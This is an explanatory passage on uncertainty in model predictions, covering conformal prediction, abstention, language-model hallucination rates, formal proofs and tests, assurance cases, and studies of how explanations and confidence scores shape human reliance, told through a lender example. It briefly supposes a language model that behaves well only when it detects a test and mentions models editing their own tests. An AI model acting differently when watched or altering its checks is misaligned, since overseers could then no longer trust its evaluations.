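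*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains why the method works. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers, the applicant's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the true outcome.

This holds even if the ensemble predicts poorly. If it gave everyone a 50% chance of repaying, every score would be 0.5 and every set would contain both outcomes, so the sets would always be correct but useless for predicting who will repay.

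For numerical predictions, the set is usually a range. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiotherapy planning. If the score were the size of the error, and the 90th smallest error were 2 units of dose, the range for a new prediction of 50 units would be 48 to 52.

#### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over cases. A lender could reach it with sets that are right for 95% of applicants in a group making up four fifths of the total, and for only 70% of the rest. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one that would hold for each input, and relies only on the average one.

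A lender can get closer to the stronger guarantee by calculating a separate cutoff for each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, covers this method, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. But small groups may have too few calibration cases for a useful cutoff. With eight cases and a 10% error target, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set must include every outcome to be safe.

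The guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of calibration cases the lender might have drawn. The cutoff from any one set of 99 cases typically has a long-run hit rate that differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

New cases must also resemble the old ones. Formally, the data must be exchangeable, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. A lender can easily break this condition without noticing, because it knows outcomes only for people it approved. If all 99 calibration borrowers scored 60 or more, the guarantee doesn't cover the applicant who scored 57. To cover that applicant, the lender would need to add cases from its trial to the calibration data, much as hospitals had to test the sepsis model on their own patients.

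*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an upper limit on how far the hit rate can fall when the condition fails. The limit is a weighted sum of changes, one for each old case. Each change is how much the distribution of the model's errors would shift if that case and the new one swapped places. If the sum is 0.05, a 90% target still gives a hit rate of at least 85%. A lender could give more weight to recent borrowers if they are more like current applicants. But to calculate the sum, the lender would have to know how much conditions had changed, and it may have no way to find out.

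### Abstention and guessing

For a yes-or-no question, conformal prediction can return a set containing both answers. A set containing both "repay" and "default" is not much use to a loan officer who has to decide. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*. They prefer selective classification, in which a model abstains unless its confidence is high enough.

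A model that predicts whether a drug will pass a given phase of clinical trials scored better when it was allowed to abstain from uncertain cases. The area under its precision-recall curve rose by a relative 32% for phase I, 21% for phase II and 13% for phase III. These gains come from leaving out uncertain cases, so they do not mean that the model became better at judging any particular trial, and someone still has to decide what to do about the trials it skipped.

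If the model with 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60% abstains below 80% confidence, its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but it answers half as many questions. Abstaining doesn't help the model that always states 70% confidence, since any threshold keeps either all of its answers or none.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention scores zero. A calibrated model with confidence *p* gains on average by answering if

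*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. If there is no penalty, as on a test that counts only correct answers, the model should always guess.

#### Language models that guess

Language models can state their confidence in words or as a percentage. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" is generated text like the rest of the output, and it may reflect how people write about confidence more than how often the model is right. Researchers can compare stated percentages with how often the answers are correct and calculate an expected calibration error (ECE), as they would for any classifier. A cruder test, which doesn't need percentages, is to check whether a model outputs "I don't know" for questions it can't answer correctly.

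Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses the second approach in a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

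Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49, although accuracy alone would have ranked them equal. The paper describes models with low hallucination rates as having effective calibration, which is a looser use of the word because the rate does not involve any stated confidence.

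Rates have since fallen for some models, but not steadily. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models do much better on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

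Someone reading an answer wants to know how often the model is wrong when it does answer. The published figures allow an estimate of this, because the benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table leaves out partial answers. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 are estimates from their net scores.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
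|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

Fable 5.2 seems to guess at least as often as Opus 5.5 when it lacks the right answer, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it gets more questions right. Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Fable 5.2 comes first with 67 points per 100 questions, and Argon comes last with 46. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, Argon comes first with about 29 points, and Fable 5.2 falls to about −29.

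A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was 51%. These figures could all be correct if they are based on different questions or divide by different totals. Artificial Analysis' benchmark also tests factual recall, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would invent a missed payment when reading someone's bank statements.

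### Outputs that people can check

Some outputs need no confidence figure because a person or a program can check them. If a model reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, however the model found the factors. Checking is often much easier than finding the answer. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and reports four missed payments with their dates, a clerk can look up those four dates without rereading everything. This check covers only part of the claim, because the clerk would not notice a fifth missed payment that the model had overlooked.

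#### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program checks the steps. If the proof passes, the theorem holds, regardless of how the model found the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

The lender could prove, for example, that one more missed payment never raises an applicant's score. For any income *i* and any number of missed payments *m*,

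score(*i*, *m* + 1) − score(*i*, *m*) = −2(*m* + 1) + 2*m* = −2

This covers every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the lender's records. No amount of testing on past borrowers could do that.

The proof depends on the checking program being sound and on the formal statement meaning what people think it means. The second condition is usually harder to verify. The theorem here is about the formula, so it would not rule out a software fault such as counting blank records as zero missed payments. To rule that out, the lender would have to prove a theorem about the software, and even that would not show that the payment records are accurate or that people with higher scores are more likely to repay.

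#### Tests

Many useful outputs, including most software, come with tests instead of proofs. A test shows that a program gave the required result on the inputs tested. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 passes in a row, on inputs that resemble those in actual use.

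A test can also leave out part of what people want. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts a list of applicants by score, then tests only whether the output scores are in order. A program that returns an empty list would pass. The developer also has to test that every applicant is in the output.

Professional benchmarks have similar problems. Artificial Analysis describes a revised test of legal work in which a document with a material hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion on the graders' list. Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1, has the same 66 tasks as the previous version but updated programs for checking the results. Developers also have to keep the tests where the model cannot edit them.

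The lender can check the arithmetic, the records and the software today, but with either method it can only estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, based on what happened to other borrowers.

### Assurance cases

A lender that has calibration results, software tests and checked records still needs to show what they establish together. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about a system, usually that it is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. The writer starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together establish it, and continues until each one is supported by evidence that a reviewer can examine. A good case also states what would undermine each claim.

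Suppose the lender wants its ensemble to approve loans automatically. The lender's main claim is that at least 90% of the people the ensemble approves in its current region over the next year will repay.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble's approvals were reliable in the test | 940 of the 1,000 people it would have approved repaid | The test took place in an unusually good year |
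| Next year's applicants will resemble those in the test | Monthly comparison of incomes and payment records | A large local employer closes |
| The software runs the tested model on correct data | Software tests, and a sample of records checked against the originals | Blank records count as zero missed payments |
| Staff will notice and respond if repayment falls | A monthly review by a manager who can suspend approvals | Most defaults appear only after many months |

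Writing out the argument shows where more evidence would help. Chance variation in the test is a minor concern, since 940 repayments out of 1,000 put the rate between about 92% and 95%. The claim about next year's applicants is much less certain, and a larger test this year would do little to support it.

Doubts about the smaller claims also add up. If each of the four has a 95% chance of being true and the main claim needs all of them, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. If the claims are independent, it is about 81%. These percentages would be judgments, and an assurance case can make weak judgments look more rigorous than they are. A reviewer who did not write the case and has a reason to look for gaps provides some protection.

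Machine learning makes such cases harder to write, partly because reviewing the code reveals little about behavior learned from data. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) identify seven main challenges for aircraft, trains and cars: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness and verifiability. An explanation helps with only one of these, and the others still need evidence. The paper covers only models that finish learning before they are used, so a model that keeps updating would need further arguments.

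### Evidence about a model's internals

Evidence about how a model works can support claims that are hard to establish by testing its outputs. Suppose the lender has to show that its ensemble never uses an applicant's postcode. Testing can show that changing the postcode made no difference for the applicants tested. But a program can search every question in every tree for the postcode. If no question uses it, changing the postcode alone cannot change any applicant's score, even though nobody can follow the ensemble's calculations as a whole. The search would not reveal whether other inputs stand in for the postcode.

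Claims about neural networks are rarely so easy to settle. Karvonen and Marks' edits to hiring models could support claims about why a model favored some applicants and whether a fix worked, but only for race and gender.

Internal evidence may be most valuable for judging whether a model will behave in use as it did in testing. For example, evidence that the chest X-ray networks relied partly on image markers was a reason to doubt that they would work at other hospitals. A language model might also behave well only in situations that resemble tests. More tests of the same kind could not reveal this, but researchers could discover it by finding that the model represents "this is a test" internally and acts differently when they suppress that representation.

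Failing to find such a representation is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have searched the wrong part of the network, or the model may represent the idea in a form their method cannot detect. An assurance case that cites a negative result should therefore also report how well the method finds planted faults.

Internal evidence can also stop applying when a developer retrains a model. The lender can repeat its search for postcodes as soon as it has a new ensemble, but it will not have direct evidence of how reliable the new approvals are until borrowers repay or default.

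## How explanations and confidence scores affect users' trust

A lender with good evidence about when its model is right will still make poor decisions if its staff accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the model. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or changing an answer to match it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and correcting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

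### Why more trust is not enough

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loan applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer reviews all 100 recommendations without explanations, then reviews a similar batch with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations the officer accepts | 70 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
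| Wrong recommendations the officer accepts | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 75 + 5 = 80 |

The officer relies on the model more and probably trusts it more, but does not make more correct decisions. The lender would also have got 80 decisions right by automatically accepting every recommendation.

More trust can still help if people are rejecting too much good advice. When a model is far more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them accept more of its outputs will improve their decisions, even if they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that this effect could account for much of the earlier evidence in favor of explanations. In one study they reviewed, people who judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51% of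 the time alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore look for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

### Confidence scores and feature attributions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers saw eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the model's. Each correct final answer earned them 5 cents, and each wrong one cost them 2 cents. Their own predictions were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. The researchers had deliberately included many cases in which the model's confidence was low.

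Some participants saw the model's confidence written as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. They used the model's answer more often than participants who saw no scores when its confidence was above 80%, but not when its confidence was lower. Those without scores used the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to hand a case to the model before seeing its prediction.

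This improved how people allocated their trust, but their final answers were no more accurate. Rejecting a doubtful answer helps only if the person has a better one. If a model is right 55% of the time on its hardest cases, someone who is right 50% of the time on those cases will, on average, make more mistakes by overruling it. Zhang and colleagues found that cases hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence.

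In a second experiment, a bar chart of SHAP attributions replaced the confidence score. The chart had no detectable effect on when people used the model or how accurate they were. But only nine people saw it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Readable models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model makes mistakes easier to catch. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the loan formula, and used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

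People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also said they were more confident in their model than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box were in theirs. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

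The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before introducing the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. A lender could try flagging unusual applications or asking officers for a provisional decision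 before showing them the score.

Explanations of opaque models may do little to help people predict the models' output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would recognize a cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. Participants first studied similar pictures, and half of them also saw maps of the pixels that had influenced the classifier. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference of less than one picture in 14.

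### Adding explanations to confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission test questions. The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants could earn a bonus for beating the model, so accepting every recommendation was a poor strategy.

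Working alone, people were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time and the model 84%. With the model's recommendation and confidence score, people reached 89%, better than either alone (complementary performance). Also highlighting the words behind the recommendation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, the model's help also improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not add a significant further gain.

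On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as with the loan officer in the table. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were obvious to most people.

The researchers tried to reduce overreliance by also showing evidence for the second most likely answer when the model was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One of the researchers also chose the highlighted passages by hand to make the explanations better. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but they were not significantly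 more accurate.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), advice from a model slightly raised participants' confidence in their decisions, but adding an explanation had no detectable further effect.

A more recent experiment found a similar pattern for accuracy but the opposite one for confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had increased. The researchers had told them that the model was historically right about 76% of the time. If the model was that accurate in the experiment, participants lost far more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones,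 and explanations did not fix this. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so this result adds little support to the earlier ones, but it gives no reason to revise them.

### People who feel better informed

The loan applicant can overestimate what an explanation reveals, even though they do not choose whether to accept the model's output. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. One group received no explanation. The others received a points system like the loan formula, Shapley attributions for a neural network, or two counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan. Participants rated how well they could change their application to get the loan, then answered two questions about which changes would help and two about how other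 changes to the applicant's circumstances would affect the result.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the outcome (1 to 7) | Correct answers on how to change it (out of 2) | Correct answers about other changes (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley attributions | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

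Shapley attributions made people feel more able to act but didn't significantly improve their answers. Counterfactuals helped people answer questions about the changes described in them, but people who received them did worse on other questions than the group with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from the other inputs. The points system did best on both tests, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models, though the study covered only one hypothetical refusal.

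People can also receive an explanation of the confidence score itself. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, describe a model that predicts with 91.5% confidence that a divorced or widowed service worker earns less than $50,000. The explanation is that this confidence would fall to 43.6% if the person were married. In two experiments with 90 people each, one about income and one about employees leaving a company, participants saw such explanations in a table, in a graph or not at all, then picked which of three people the model would be most confident about.

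Both formats improved people's answers and raised their trust. In the income experiment, the graph raised trust more than the table did, but understanding did not differ significantly between the two. Le and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the model appropriately or made better decisions, so the extra trust could have been helpful or harmful. Their confidence scores are easy to misread because each score is the gap between the probabilities of the two outcomes. A score of 43.6% means that the model gives its prediction a probability of about 72%.

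### Long answers from language models

People who use a language model usually see its answer and explanation but not the probability it assigns to that answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which have all since been replaced, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others were short trivia questions.

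The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People rated answers as more likely to be correct when they came with long explanations than with short ones, and more likely with short ones than with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that one possible cause is training models on people's preferences, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers.

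When the wording of answers matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this match by analyzing only the responses in which an uncertain answer began with words like "I am not sure" and a confident one with "I am sure." But participants did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

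Such wording is only as reliable as the confidence it expresses. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that the models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. A user who accepted their stated confidence would therefore rely on them too much.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an output is worth the effort. They suggest that earlier explanations often failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. Someone who has to read a whole passage to assess an explanation might as well answer the question without the model.

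A rough version of this reasoning is that checking pays if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose one in five of a model's outputs is wrong, a check always finds the mistake, and each missed mistake gives a loan officer 30 minutes of extra work. Each check then prevents an average of 6 minutes of extra work. If a check takes 10 minutes, the officer will save time by accepting every output without checking. If an explanation shortens the check to 2 minutes, checking saves time.

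The researchers tested their argument in five maze studies with 731 participants. In the first, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting made little difference on the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, which had 50 × 50 cells, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. At that size, checking a highlighted route for walls is much easier than solving the maze.

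In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check. For instance, a highlighted route reduced it more than written directions such as "left, up, right, up." Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results suggest that people do not inevitably defer to a model that provides explanations.

The mazes were a favorable case because anyone can recognize a wall and every wrong explanation contained a visible error. Errors in explanations of a loan score are rarely this easy to see. If a language model lists the dates of missed payments, a clerk can quickly look them up, but the clerk can't check an attribution of −6 for missed payments in the same way.

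### Giving reasons and confidence together

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, propose that systems give people reasons, counterfactuals and confidence together. They think people should be able to treat a system somewhat like an expert colleague, though one without a colleague's social responsibility. In their view, these three fit the way people ordinarily justify their beliefs to each other, while feature attributions are hard for non-specialists to turn into reasons.

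Zhang and colleagues provide the best support for including confidence scores, since their participants used the scores sensibly. The same experiment is weak evidence against attributions because so few participants saw them. Dorsch and Moll rely on Le and colleagues for counterfactuals, but misreport the study as showing that explanations made people more accurate and more willing to switch to the model's answer. Participants got better at predicting the model's confidence, and the researchers didn't measure decisions or switching. In John-Mathews' study, counterfactuals helped people with some questions and hurt them on others.

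Bansal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against combining reasons with confidence, because participants who saw both did no better than those who saw only confidence. Dorsch and Moll also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people relied too much on confidence scores only when the scores appeared alone. According to Dorsch and Moll, however, the remedies that worked were showing how accurate the person was compared with the model, or asking for the person's answer first, and neither gives a reason for the model's output. None of these experiments gave people all three kinds of information at once, so the full proposal remains untested.

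Dorsch and Moll also make their case easier by judging explanations mainly on whether they make a system seem trustworthy. They do this to simplify the argument, and they agree that the real aim is for people to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Many of the results they cite do not show that an explanation achieved that aim.

A better argument for combining confidence with reasons is that confidence can show people where to check, and a good reason can make the check quick. In the earlier example, an output with 60% confidence would justify a check of up to 12 minutes, while one with 99% confidence would justify only about 20 seconds. An officer whose check takes 2 minutes would check the first output and accept the second without checking. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated and the officer can verify the reason. The highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' study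 probably did not save people much reading.

### From the laboratory to a bank

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars for unfamiliar tasks. They spent around 17 seconds on each beer review. Loan officers have knowledge that a model may lack, so they might be better at replacing its doubtful answers. They also face more serious consequences for mistakes, and the maze study suggests that people check more when the stakes are higher. But they have a queue of applications to get through, and they may stop checking after months of good recommendations. A half-hour experiment cannot show which of these effects is larger.

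Laboratory tasks also tend to make model errors more common and feedback faster than in real work. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the officer has few chances to learn what the model's mistakes look like.

Evidence from professionals is limited and mixed. Ye and Johnson measured auditors' attitudes, not whether the auditors caught mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues cite a gain for radiologists but losses in other studies.

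A lender could use past loan applications with known outcomes, including some from its trial of applicants below the cut-off, to run the kind of application-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose. It would need to count both the wrong recommendations that officers accepted and the right ones they rejected, because one could fall while the other rises.
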